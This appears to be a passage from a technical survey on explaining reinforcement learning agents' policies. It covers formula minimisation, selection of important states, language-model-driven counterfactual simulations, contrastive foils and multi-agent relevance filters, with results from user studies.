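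Even finding an answer close to the shortest can still be hard. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σ₂ᵖ minimization problems*, showed that several variants are hard to approximate even within a factor close to the cube root of the input size, or close to its square root. For an input of size one million, the cube root is 100. These worst-case results about large inputs don't show that an ordinary robot's policy is hard to describe.

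### What heuristic minimisers gain and give up

Circuit designers faced the same problem with far more inputs than an explanation interface is likely to have. They turned to heuristic minimisers, which look for a short formula but don't guarantee the shortest. The best known is ESPRESSO, which Robert Brayton and colleagues developed in the early 1980s. According to *The complexity of formula minimization*, designers routinely use heuristics to solve fairly large instances.

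ESPRESSO improves a list of clauses step by step. It first expands each clause by deleting conditions, as long as the clause still covers no non-target. It then removes any clause whose targets the others already cover. For the three sensors, these steps could produce four clauses:

- C reports a fault and A does not (0x1)
- B reports a fault and A does not (01x)
- A reports a fault and C does not (1x0)
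- A reports a fault and B does not (10x)

Each clause covers a target that the other three do not, so the program cannot delete any of them, even though a three-clause answer exists. ESPRESSO therefore shrinks some clauses and expands them again in another direction. State 011 fits both 0x1 and 01x, so the program can shrink 0x1 to 001. It can then expand 001 to x01, which also covers 101. That makes 10x unnecessary and leaves three clauses. On larger problems the program may stop before it reaches the shortest formula, and usually nobody can tell how much longer its formula is.

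The program avoids having to list all the prime implicants. Suppose the 63 logged states of the three rescue robots divide into 31 targets and 32 non-targets. A simple pass tries to delete each of 18 conditions from each target and checks every attempt against the non-targets, which takes at most 31 × 18 × 32 = 17,856 comparisons.

The formula is still correct for every state on the two lists, so most users lose little if it has five clauses instead of four. The result can also depend on the order in which the program tries its deletions, which is a more practical drawback. A small addition to the log may then change the wording of the answer to the same question, and the user could mistake this for a change in the robot's behaviour. Keeping the order constant would help. A heuristic also cannot shorten an answer whose shortest form is already long.

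### Actions to compare

Every action adds another "when" question, with its own set of target states, and another possible foil for each decision. An agent with four actions has 12 possible pairs of actual action and foil, while one with 100 actions has 9,900. The interface computes an answer only when someone asks a question, but a developer who wants to test the answers has many more to check.

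Actions can multiply in the same way as features. The HIV agent chooses whether to give each of two types of drug, which makes four actions. Ten types would make 1,024. Robot software often has functions with parameters, such as the shelf number in "go to shelf 12". If the interface treats each shelf number as a separate action, a warehouse with 500 shelves has 500 actions for that one function. A parameter such as a pump's voltage can take any value in a range, so there is no finite list of actions until someone groups the values.

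Adding actions also leaves fewer logged examples of each one. A log of 10,000 steps contains an average of 2,500 examples per action when there are four actions, but fewer than 10 when there are 1,024. Answers about the rare actions will be the least reliable. Grouping these actions, for example into "go to any shelf in the next aisle", gives the interface more examples for each answer.

"What" questions scale better because answering them doesn't require the minimiser. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the work grows at most in proportion to the product of the number of agents in the question, the number of joint states and the number of joint actions. The number of joint actions can be very large, since three robots with five actions each have 125 and four have 625. The answers may also become long lists. For the question of what a drone does when it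 detects the victim, the baseline version's answer was that it can rescue the victim, move or wait, which is of little use for predicting what the drone will do next.

### Clauses to read

A minimal formula is only the shortest one that the chosen predicates allow, so it can still be long. Suppose a robot accepts a part if its colour, size and material match the customer's order, and there are two options for each. The log has six predicates, such as "the order is for a red part" and "the part is red". Eight of the 64 combinations are matches. Any two of the eight differ in at least two predicates, so none of them can merge, and the shortest answer has eight clauses with six conditions each. At five words per condition, the robot needs 240 words to explain its matching rule, which takes more than a minute and a half at ordinary speaking speed.

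Three new predicates ("the colour matches", "the size matches" and "the material matches") would reduce the answer to one clause with three conditions. A minimiser would not introduce them, because it can only combine the predicates it has. Describing the exceptions also shortens the answer. With the original predicates, the combinations that do not match need only six clauses of two conditions each, so an answer that begins "I accept the part unless …" has 12 conditions instead of 48.

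The worst case is a parity rule, under which the agent acts when an odd number of predicates are true. Wolfram Science's *[Boolean] formula sizes* gives the maximum for n predicates as 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, which parity reaches, so a parity rule on six predicates needs 32 clauses. The same page shows that 158 of the 256 possible rules on three predicates (62%) fit into two clauses or fewer, but only 1,886 of the 65,536 rules on four predicates (3%) do. An agent's policy is not a random rule, and a sensible developer chooses predicates that bear on its decisions. But if the predicates have little to do with those decisions, the agent's answers may be about as long as those for random rules.

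Some experiments with readers give indirect evidence about the effect of length. Mishra and colleagues measured how long ten students took to decide they understood an explanation. For "why" questions, the students averaged 39.7 seconds with the visual interface and 97.8 seconds with the much wordier text. The averages were 58.5 and 86.9 seconds for "why not" questions, and 56.2 and 55.8 seconds for "when" questions. Some students gave up on the text, which makes its times unreliable. The interfaces also differed in format, and the students reported their own understanding without being tested.

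The search-and-rescue researchers did test understanding. Their 116 participants answered six questions using explanations from the baseline method and six using explanations from a version that filters out irrelevant robots and predicates. On average, they got 2.3 right with the baseline and 5.2 with the filter. The filter also made sure that answers mentioned the other robots a task required, which the baseline sometimes left out, and this probably accounts for much of the difference. The filtered answers were not always shorter. In the three-robot case, both methods produced four clauses for a "when" question, and for a "why not" question the filtered answer had two clauses while the baseline had one. Cutting answers down to a fixed length would therefore not necessarily bring the same benefit.

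### When to decline to answer

If the shortest formula is still too long, Hayes and Shah's system can decline to answer. This is better than giving an explanation nobody can follow, and a co-worker learns not to rely on a simple rule. But the system will decline most often when asked about complicated behaviour, which people may find hardest to work out themselves.

A sensible limit would count conditions as well as clauses, since three clauses with two conditions each are much easier to follow than three with ten each. It would also be lower for spoken answers than for answers on a screen, which users can reread. The developer can set the limit by giving a few intended users answers of different lengths and checking whether they can predict the agent's next action.

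A refusal is more useful if it comes with a reason and a next step. The robot could report that its full answer has 48 conditions and ask whether the user is interested in a particular order or kind of part. Narrowing the question fixes some of the predicates, which shortens the formula. If the user asks only about orders for large red steel parts, the eight clauses in the matching example become one. The robot could also give only the most common cases and their coverage, as PolicyExplainer does.

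### Estimating which limit comes first

Suppose a developer is planning an interface for one warehouse robot with 12 predicates, eight actions and a log of 50,000 steps. There are at most 4,096 abstract states, which an interface could go through in about four seconds at a millisecond each. The 531,441 possible patterns fit easily on a laptop, and each decision has only seven foils. The answer, however, could have up to 2,048 clauses, so the developer should test its length first. If three such robots work as a team and the interface combines all their predicates, n rises to 36 and there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ possible patterns. Exact minimisation then fails before the length of the answer becomes a problem.

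A developer can quickly check a trial log for signs that answers will be long. After converting the states to abstract states, the developer looks at each target's neighbours, the combinations that differ from it in one predicate. If all of them are non-targets, the target cannot merge with anything and needs its own clause that mentions every predicate. All eight matching combinations in the parts example are of this kind. Counting such targets takes only n look-ups per target, and the answer will have at least as many clauses as there are such targets. A low count doesn't guarantee a short answer, especially if much of the log is missing.

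The developer can also plot the number of distinct abstract states against the length of the log. If the curve is still rising steadily at the end, the log has too little data, and a short answer may be short only because the exceptions are missing from the log.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out | Too many predicates for exact minimisation, often because the interface combines several agents | Remove predicates and agents that don't bear on the question, or use a heuristic minimiser |
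| Too little data | Many possible situations or actions, few of them in the log | Run the agent in a simulator from the missing situations, use fewer levels per feature, or group similar actions |
| Run-on answer | Target states that can't merge, often because a useful predicate is missing | Add a predicate for the missing relation, describe the exceptions, or give the most common cases and their coverage |
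| Refusal | The shortest formula exceeds the length limit, or the predicates can't separate the agent's actions | Report which of these happened, then narrow the question or add a predicate |

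## Choosing which states to examine

A query-based interface can answer questions by examining only some of the states. It can take states from the agent's ordinary runs, pick those where the choice of action matters most, or use one state to represent a group of similar ones. It can also simulate only the situations a question concerns, after the question is asked. Each method saves work by leaving out states, so an answer can be wrong if those states would have changed it.

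### Sampling from the agent's own runs

A log of the agent's runs usually contains few distinct abstract states, like the 63 out of 262,144 that the three rescue robots reached. One reason is that predicates depend on each other. The camera has nearly always detected a part by the time the part comes within reach, so states where "within reach" is true and "detected" is false hardly ever occur. Runs also tend to start in similar situations, and a trained agent usually takes the same action in the same state, so the runs follow similar paths. The agent also learns to avoid situations that bring penalties. If a robot always stops before anyone can open the guard, its log has no state in which the arm is moving and the guard is open.

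A log of ordinary operation is a good basis for questions about that operation, but not for questions about unusual events, such as "What do you do if somebody opens the guard while you are moving?" A developer can add the missing states by starting simulated runs in unusual states or by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. It is best to keep these states separate from the ordinary log, because they don't show how often anything happens in normal use.

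If a behaviour never appears in the log, the length of the log limits how common the behaviour can be. If its probability is p, the chance (1 − p)ⁿ that n independent samples all miss it falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the robot never inspects with the guard open in 1,000 independent samples, we can be 95% confident that it does so less than 0.3% of the time.

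Because consecutive steps are not independent, a cautious developer counts runs instead of steps. If the behaviour never appears in 200 separate runs, it occurs in fewer than about 1.5% of runs. A robot that makes 1,000 runs a day could still show it 15 times a day. For a claim about one situation, n is the number of samples from that situation. If the feed was off in only 20 of 10,000 independent samples, and the robot waited in all 20, it might still inspect up to 14% of the time when the feed is off.

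The calculation also assumes that every state had its normal chance of entering the sample, so it does not hold for hand-picked states. If the HIV agent recommended a certain drug combination in none of its 568 selected states, it would be wrong to conclude that the agent recommends it to fewer than 3/568, or about 0.5%, of patients.

### Ranking states by importance

Much of a typical log is uneventful, so researchers have looked for ways to pick out the states where the decision matters. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the gap between the best and worst Q-values in a state:

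I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Saulières traces this notion of importance to work by Clouse in 1996. In Amir and Amir's version, the program plays 50 simulated games and calculates the gap at each step. It keeps the five highest-ranking states found so far, replacing the lowest when a new state ranks above it. Each state becomes a 40-step clip, so that viewers can see what led up to the decision and what followed.

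Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead compare the best Q-value with the mean. They call a state critical if this gap exceeds a chosen threshold, so acting at random there would do much worse than acting well. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a third measure, the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, taken from earlier work by Huber and colleagues. The three measures can give conflicting results even for two states with four actions each.

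| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9, −20 | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

In the first state, three actions are about equally good and one is disastrous. In the second, only one action is worth taking. The best-minus-worst measure ranks the first state higher, while the other two measures rank the second higher. Someone worried about accidents will want to see the first state, but someone who wants to know what the agent is trying to do will learn more from the second, because the choice among the three good actions in the first hardly matters.

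The number of actions also affects the measures. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, 99 with a Q-value of 10 and one with −20. Best minus worst is 30, but best minus mean is only 0.3, so the state scores low on the second measure despite having one very bad action. But Amir and Amir warn that their own measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that importance is defined differently in each environment because the possible actions differ.

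All three measures need Q-values. For an agent that has only action probabilities, Huang and colleagues suggest using entropy, which is low when the agent nearly always picks the same action in a state. But ordinary training can produce an agent that picks actions almost deterministically in every state, which would make every state count as critical. They therefore used a training method that also rewards the agent for acting randomly where the choice makes little difference. Even with that method, they found Q-values more reliable.

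### How well importance ranking works

Amir and Amir tested their clips with three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose which one should play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent (right choices divided by wrong ones) were 2.4 times as high with the important clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early. An interface that relies on logs of only the first few minutes of each run could mislead its users in the same way.

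Important states often resemble each other, so five clips may all show Pac-Man escaping from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This lets the summary keep states that are less important but different. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with this variant as with the original for the two agents that were hardest to tell apart. The difference was not significant for the other two pairs.

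Choosing the better of two players is a different task from predicting what an agent will do. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier user studies of this kind focused mainly on how proficient people thought the agents were. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that states with a large gap are not necessarily states a policy aims for. For example, being in a corridor with a ghost close behind is a state with a large gap, but a good player tries to avoid it.

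The ranking also relies on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong in the states where the agent has a fault. A self-driving car that has never learned to stop for red lights would assign similar Q-values to stopping and driving on, so the measure would rank red lights as unimportant. Amir and Amir suggest combining the rankings of several agents, which would help if the agents did not all share the fault.

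People may not notice when a set of examples lacks an important state. Huang and colleagues divided 72 participants among six conditions and showed them sets of critical states from the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to return a ball. Some saw a correct set, some a set with a wrong action, and some a set that lacked one important state. Omitting that state suggested that the paddle would miss balls coming from above. The wrong action sharply reduced people's trust, but the missing state did not significantly lower their ratings. There was weak evidence that people who saw the incomplete set took control of the paddle more often. Pong is a simple game, and Huang and colleagues think people may have assumed that the policy would cope with the missing case.

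A ranking can also make a computed answer worse. In the inspection example, suppose that missing a part within reach is serious but every other mistake wastes only a moment. A strict ranking might keep just the state in which the robot inspects. That would leave no non-targets, so the shortest formula true of the remaining state would have no conditions. The low-ranked states in which the robot waits are needed to work out when it inspects. It is safer to compute the formula from an ordinary sample with the important states added, and to use the ranking only to decide which examples to show first.

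### The HIV agent's 568 states

PolicyExplainer uses two of these measures. Mishra and colleagues selected the 568 states of their HIV agent with Amir and Amir's importance function, and the interface lists them in order of the gap between the best and mean Q-values. For this agent, which has four actions, a state with Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and −20 would be selected before one with 12, 0, 0 and 0, but listed below it.

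Two of the ten students who tried PolicyExplainer particularly liked the ordered list, and one used it to work out why a taxi with a passenger on board loses more by driving away from the destination. But selecting states changes what every count in the interface means. If the pie chart shows that a rule covers 40% of states, that is 40% of the states on the list, and the share of patients could be much higher or lower. Amir and Amir make a similar point about clips, and recommend telling people how likely each situation is so that they do not give a striking event too much weight.

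### Clustering and embedding states

Mishra and colleagues propose two ways to handle larger problems but leave both to future work. The first is to cluster the important states so that the interface can explain similar ones together. The second is to embed the states, replacing each state's long list of features with a few calculated coordinates that keep similar states close together.

Clustering works well if the agent takes the same action in every state of a cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 100 states, and the robot waits in 97 and inspects in three. A single representative state will probably show the robot waiting and leave out the three exceptions. Splitting the states by action before clustering them avoids this, but two clusters with different actions may then overlap, and the interface will have to show what separates them. Once the states are logged, checking the agent's action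 in every member of a cluster takes little computation.

The measure of similarity can also come from behaviour. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) propose grouping states in which many different strategies take a similar action. The strategies could come from people who each program an agent for the same task. If nearly all of them treat two situations alike, a user probably doesn't need to see both. But this would hide a distinction that only the agent under examination makes. For example, a fault in training might make a robot stop for one colour of part.

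Embedding helps people look for patterns. PolicyExplainer arranges states on a two-dimensional map according to their features and colours them by action. One of the three HIV researchers noticed clusters on the map and took them as a sign that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. The same researcher also spotted an outlying state. But a coordinate that mixes six blood values has no name, and "I give both drugs when the first coordinate is below 0.3" would mean nothing to a doctor, so the interface has to use the original features to put an answer into words.

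Choosing fewer states does not shorten the description of each one, so Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne treat the selection of states and their representation as separate problems. Each of the 568 HIV states still has six features. In the example of the robot that matches parts to orders, leaving out four of the eight matching combinations halves the number of clauses, but each remaining clause still needs all six conditions to exclude its neighbours. If the developer leaves out those neighbours too, the clauses get shorter, but only because the formula no longer has to classify the neighbours correctly.

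### Simulation on demand

An interface with a simulator can run just the few situations relevant to a question after someone asks it. To answer "Why didn't you inspect that part?", it restores the state where the robot skipped the inspection, makes the robot inspect the part, returns control to the policy and compares the result with what actually happened. At a millisecond per step, ten runs of 200 steps take two seconds, no matter how many states the agent could be in.

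These runs show the consequences of the foil. To find the conditions behind a decision, the interface instead changes the situation and leaves the policy in control. For example, it could move the part within reach and check whether the robot now inspects it. The same method can separate a cause from a coincidence. If a signal lamp lights up with a part, the interface can switch off the lamp to check which of the two the robot responds to.

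The foil may do badly in a single run through bad luck, so the interface can run both versions repeatedly and report how often each outcome occurs. The 3/n rule suits this case because separate simulated runs can be independent. After 100 runs without a collision, the probability of a collision from that starting state is below about 3% in the simulator, but it may be higher on the factory floor.

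A "when" question is harder to answer this way because it doesn't come with a starting state. One option, which Saulières describes, is a method by Rupprecht and colleagues (2020) that uses a generative model to produce states that score highly on a measure the user chooses, such as the Q-value of a given action. This can find situations missing from the agent's log, but some of the states may be impossible in practice, and a few examples do not give a rule for the whole policy.

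### Language models that run the simulations

Recent systems use a language model to turn a question into a simulation. A forerunner, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), instead gave a language model a compact representation of the agent's behaviour, learned from observed states and actions. In user studies, its explanations were as helpful as a human expert's, but people can find an explanation helpful even if it is wrong about the policy.

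TalkToAgent, the system for a four-tank water process, divides the work among five language-model components. One chooses the tool, one writes code, one checks the resulting behaviour, one suggests repairs and one explains the results. A user can ask what would happen with fixed pump voltages, with a "more conservative" controller, or with a completely different set of rules. For the conservative version, the system smooths the agent's actions:

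new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

With α at 0.3, each pump moves only 30% of the way towards the agent's chosen voltage per step. For a different set of rules, such as a pump that is either high or low, the language model writes a short program and the simulator runs it for the period in question.

Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 chose tools with high accuracy on 90 questions they had generated themselves. Adding a few worked examples to its instructions raised the accuracy by only about one percentage point. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 85.0% without examples. Most mistakes involved vague requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle. Real users would probably make more requests like these.

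Writing new rules was less reliable. The researchers tested ten such requests and repeated them seven times. The first program often crashed or did something other than what the user had asked. In one case, a pump that was supposed to run at its maximum whenever a tank was low did not always do so. The checking component caught this and the system tried again, up to ten times. The component that suggests repairs reduced the number of attempts and failures. However, the checker is itself a language model, so a wrong program that it accepted would count as a success.

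Kim and colleagues judged the written explanations only by reading them, and some of the examples they printed overstate what the simulation showed. After one 200-second simulated comparison with fixed voltages, the system concluded that the original controller's actions were "superior for maintaining stability". That run shows only that one pair of fixed voltages did worse at one moment. Another question was about doing the opposite of the agent's action to stop the level in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way. The researchers thought this helped tank 1 immediately but made tank 2 worse. But one printed answer to this question leaves out the benefit and describes control as getting worse both immediately and in the long run.

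In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) present AXIS, a system in which a language model runs a series of experiments to explain the behaviour of cars in a driving simulator. The model can add a car, remove one, make one act differently, or look up what a car was doing at a given time. After each round it drafts an explanation and decides whether to continue, for up to ten rounds. When a user asked why a car had moved to the left lane, one model reran the simulation without the car that was merging in front. The first car then stayed in its lane, which supported the explanation that it had moved to avoid the merging car.

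The test used ten driving scenarios and five language models. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 against an expert's account and then used the explanation to predict the car's next action from four options.

| Language model | Correctness without AXIS | Correctness with AXIS | Next action without AXIS | Next action with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% |
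| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 59% | 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but three of the five got worse at predicting the next action. Claude predicted 53% of actions correctly with no explanation. The standard errors are about 10 or 11 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also scored AXIS on the best round of each conversation, which they picked using the evaluator's ratings of preference and correctness. They had no rounds to choose from for the models without AXIS, and a real user would not know which round was best, so I would treat the gains as an upper estimate.

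Around the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a car that it had not yet tested, then base its whole explanation on that run and ignore the earlier ones. Its scores dropped, then mostly recovered a round later. DeepSeek-V3 used fewer queries that remove a car or change its behaviour, and had the lowest correctness score of the five models. Models with up to 7 billion parameters could not do the task and only copied text from their instructions.

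Neither Kim and colleagues nor Gyevnár and colleagues counted the statements in the answers that the simulated runs did not support. Newer models may make fewer such statements, but users still need a way to spot them. An interface can use a fixed template to print the starting state, the change it made, the number of runs and the measured outcome, with the language model's explanation underneath. Users would then see a claim that the original controller is better in general alongside the single 200-second comparison it is based on.

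## Handling many actions and many agents

Examining fewer states still leaves many actions, such as the warehouse robot's trips to 500 different shelves or the joint actions of a team. An interface can group similar actions for one agent, but for a team it also has to select the agents that matter to a question.

### Grouping actions that differ only in a value

If the interface ignores the shelf number and treats every trip as the same action, the log has plenty of examples of it, and the minimiser might return "I go to a shelf when I have an open order and am carrying nothing." From this, a co-worker can tell when the robot will set off, but not where it will go.

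To include the destination, a developer can write predicates that relate the parameter to the state, such as "the shelf holds the ordered part" and "another robot is at the shelf". Each trip then gives 500 rows, one per shelf, and only the row for the chosen shelf is a target. The two predicates reduce these rows to at most four combinations of true and false. The answer might be "I go to a shelf when it holds the ordered part and no other robot is there", which covers all 500 shelves in one clause.

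If two shelves hold the part and the robot picks the nearer one, the same combination appears as both a target and a non-target. The developer then needs another predicate, such as "no other shelf with the part is closer". Grouping can also hide a fault that affects only one shelf, so the shelf numbers are worth keeping in the log for an engineer who wants to ask about a particular shelf.

### Choosing the foil

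When a person does not name the foil, the interface has to prompt for it or guess it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the foil as the event the person expected, and an interface cannot observe that expectation.

One guess at the foil is the agent's second-best action. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) compares the future states that a taxi agent expects after its best and second-best actions. In one case, this revealed two different plans that were equally good. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* also used the second-best action or policy as the foil in some of the explanations it showed to 82 people. This works less well for actions with parameters, because the second-best action after "go to shelf 12" may be "go to shelf 13". Ranking groups of actions by the highest Q-value in each could give a more useful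 foil, such as "go and recharge".

But the user may never have considered the second-best action. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) instead estimates which rule the user most likely expected to apply in the situation, and takes the foil from that rule.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how much the foil can shorten an answer. BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents choose among plans written by a developer, so they are easier to explain than a learned policy. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you do that?" has six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. If the user asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, the answer has only two reasons: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

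When the user names no foil, Winikoff's method computes an answer for every action the agent could have taken instead at the same decision point, and reports every reason that appears in at least one of those answers. This avoids guessing the foil, but the combined answer may be long. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, naming the foil kept answers short. Once the full answer had more than about ten reasons, its length kept growing while the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length.

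Of the 104 people in Winikoff's analysis, most preferred the shorter, contrastive answer in two of six scenarios and the full answer in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full answer, the contrastive answer explained why a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people may not have had that alternative in mind, and recommends letting them state their own. People who saw contrastive answers trusted the robots more than those who saw full answers, but Winikoff did not test whether participants could predict the robots' actions.

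### Continuous actions

An agent that controls a pump may never have set it to exactly 3 volts. To answer "Why didn't you set the pump to 3 volts?", the interface needs a way to measure the distance between actions and a limit on how far an action can be from 3 volts and still count as the foil.

The water-tank system in TalkToAgent has two pumps, each with a range of 0.1 to 10 volts. A limit of 0.1 volts on either side of the foil covers about 2% of that range. If the logged voltages were spread evenly, a log of 10,000 steps would contain about 200 examples of the foil for one pump. If the user named a voltage for each pump, and the two varied independently, only about four steps would match. A wider limit gives more examples, but it may count the agent's actual choice as an example of the foil.

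Kim and colleagues avoid this search by simulating the foil. A word such as "conservative" describes many possible voltage sequences, and the language model converts it into a value of α in the smoothing formula. Values above 1 make the agent's changes more aggressive.

"Opposite" behaviour needs a different formula. With α at −1, the smoothing formula would double the gap between the new action and the agent's action at every step if the agent held its voltage constant. TalkToAgent instead measures changes from the first action in the period:

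new action = first action + α × (agent's action − first action)

If the agent raises a pump's voltage from 3 to 4, setting α to −1 gives the opposite action, which lowers it to 2. GPT-4.1 chose suitable values of α for all the test questions, but two engineers might mean different things by "conservative", so the interface should show the value GPT-4.1 chose.

An interface can also search for a better alternative when the user has no foil in mind. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that earns more reward than the recorded one while differing from it as little as possible. They measure the distance between the two sequences as

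D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

Here aₜ is the recorded action at step t, a′ₜ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The distance is relative to the recorded action, so raising an insulin dose from 0.10 to 0.15 units adds about 0.5, while raising it from 1.00 to 1.05 adds about 0.05. If the recorded dose is zero, the change is divided by δ alone. With δ at 0.01, a change from 0 to 0.03 units adds 3, so the choice of δ can decide which alternative counts as closest.

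To find the alternatives, Dong and colleagues train a second policy on the original reward minus a penalty for distance. In one example, an hour of recorded insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient earned a reward of 12.8. The best of three alternatives earned 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. It also followed the prescription to inject 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. A doctor may not accept an alternative that breaks this rule.

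On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine controls, the method found at least one better sequence for 81% of the test cases. Rerunning the original policy did so for 61%, so a higher reward is only weak evidence that the recorded actions were at fault. When the researchers required the lander to switch off its engines at low sideways speeds, the method's success rate dropped to 31%. The test set had just 12 cases, and there was no user study.

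The method can answer "What would have been better?", as measured by the agent's own reward, but not "Why didn't you give two units?" To answer the second question, an interface could use the same distance measure to find the nearest recorded state in which the policy gave about two units.

### An abstraction of a team's behaviour

In the main example of *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a drone and two ground robots have three tasks on a grid. Rescuing a victim takes the drone and one ground robot, and removing an obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can fight a fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way.

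Each robot has six predicates, which record whether it has detected or completed each of the three tasks. A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell. A joint abstract state combines the predicate values of all three robots, so it has 18 yes/no values.

The researchers run the trained policy and record the joint state before each step, the joint action, and the joint state that follows. They convert both states to predicate values and count how often each action leads from one abstract state to another. The resulting map of the team's observed behaviour has 577 transitions between the 63 states that the three robots reached. The team made each transition at least once, but the policy might also produce transitions that aren't on the map.

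The map can also summarise the team's behaviour. The program gives each transition a length of −log p, where p is its probability, and finds the shortest path to the goal. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable one. A chart then shows, in order, which robots complete which tasks. In a user study, people answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with these charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path.

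### The baseline and the relevance filter

The baseline answers "When does the drone rescue the victim?" by checking each joint state on the map. A state is a target if at least one joint action recorded there includes the drone's rescue action, and a non-target otherwise. The minimiser then works on all 18 predicate values and returns two clauses. The drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and that robot does not detect the obstacle.

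The fire and the obstacle are not directly relevant to the rescue. They appear in the answer because their values happened to separate the targets from the non-targets on this map. The answer also leaves out the help of a ground robot, which the rescue requires.

The improved method adds a relevance filter, a set of rules that a developer writes from knowledge of the task. For the rescue question, the rules supply three lists:

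- the relevant agents, which are the drone and both ground robots
- the relevant features, which are whether a robot has detected the victim and whether it has completed the rescue
- the relevant sets of actions, which are the drone and the first ground robot both rescuing, or the drone and the second ground robot both rescuing.

With the list of action sets, a state is now a target only if one of its recorded joint actions contains a complete set, so the drone's rescue action alone is not enough. The lists of agents and features determine which variables the minimiser receives. Three agents with two features each give 6 Boolean variables instead of 18, and at most 64 combinations instead of 262,144.

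In one such answer from the user study, robot III rescues a victim when it and either robot I or robot II detect the victim. The filter can also make answers to "why not" questions mention every robot that a task needs. In another example, two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither of them detects it.

### Running time and length

The researchers tested both versions on a laptop, with a limit of one hour per question. Besides search and rescue, they used a warehouse where robots deliver items and a foraging game where agents collect food. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives these results for "when" questions:

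| Task and number of agents | Time without filter | Time with filter | Clauses without filter | Clauses with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 3 | 72.4 ms | 1.2 ms | 4 | 4 |
| Search and rescue, 4 | Over an hour | 31.4 ms | No answer | 6 |
| Search and rescue, 5 | Over an hour | 73.6 ms | No answer | 10 |
| Warehouse, 4 | 3.3 s | 82.7 ms | 12 | 5 |
| Warehouse, 19 | Over an hour | 3.9 s | No answer | 7 |
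| Foraging, 4 | 3.6 s | 1.4 ms | 10 | 2 |
| Foraging, 9 | Over an hour | 200.2 ms | No answer | 2 |

The filter helps less when many agents are relevant. If a rescue could involve any of ten ground robots, the filter would have to keep all ten, and the robots and the drone together would give 22 variables.

The answer would also need a separate clause for each possible helper. If any two of five robots could do a task, the ten possible pairs might need ten clauses. This repetition may be part of why the five-agent search-and-rescue answer is long. A predicate that counts robots, such as "at least one ground robot detects the victim", could replace a series of clauses. The answer would no longer name the robots, but a user who only needs to know whether help is available might not need the names.

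"What" questions, which don't need the minimiser, took little time to answer with or without the filter. The program only has to collect the actions recorded in the states that meet the user's condition. The map for the 19 warehouse robots contained 1,500 transitions, and the program answered in about 20 milliseconds.

For these questions, the filter keeps only the actions relevant to the user's condition and reports the most frequent one. The baseline listed three actions the drone might take when it detects the victim, while the filtered answer says only that the drone is most likely to rescue the victim. The filtered answer is easier to use, but "most likely" applies only to the actions the filter kept. If the developer's rules left out moving and waiting, the answer would be the same even if the drone usually moved away. It would be safer to report how often the drone rescues the victim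 among all its recorded actions in those states.

### What the user study measured

The questions in the 116-person study covered two grid sizes and all three question types. For example, a participant read an explanation of when robot III rescues a victim, looked at a map, and decided whether the robot would rescue one in that situation. Participants answered more questions correctly with the filter (5.2 out of 6, against 2.3 without it) and rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven scales, including satisfaction and trust.

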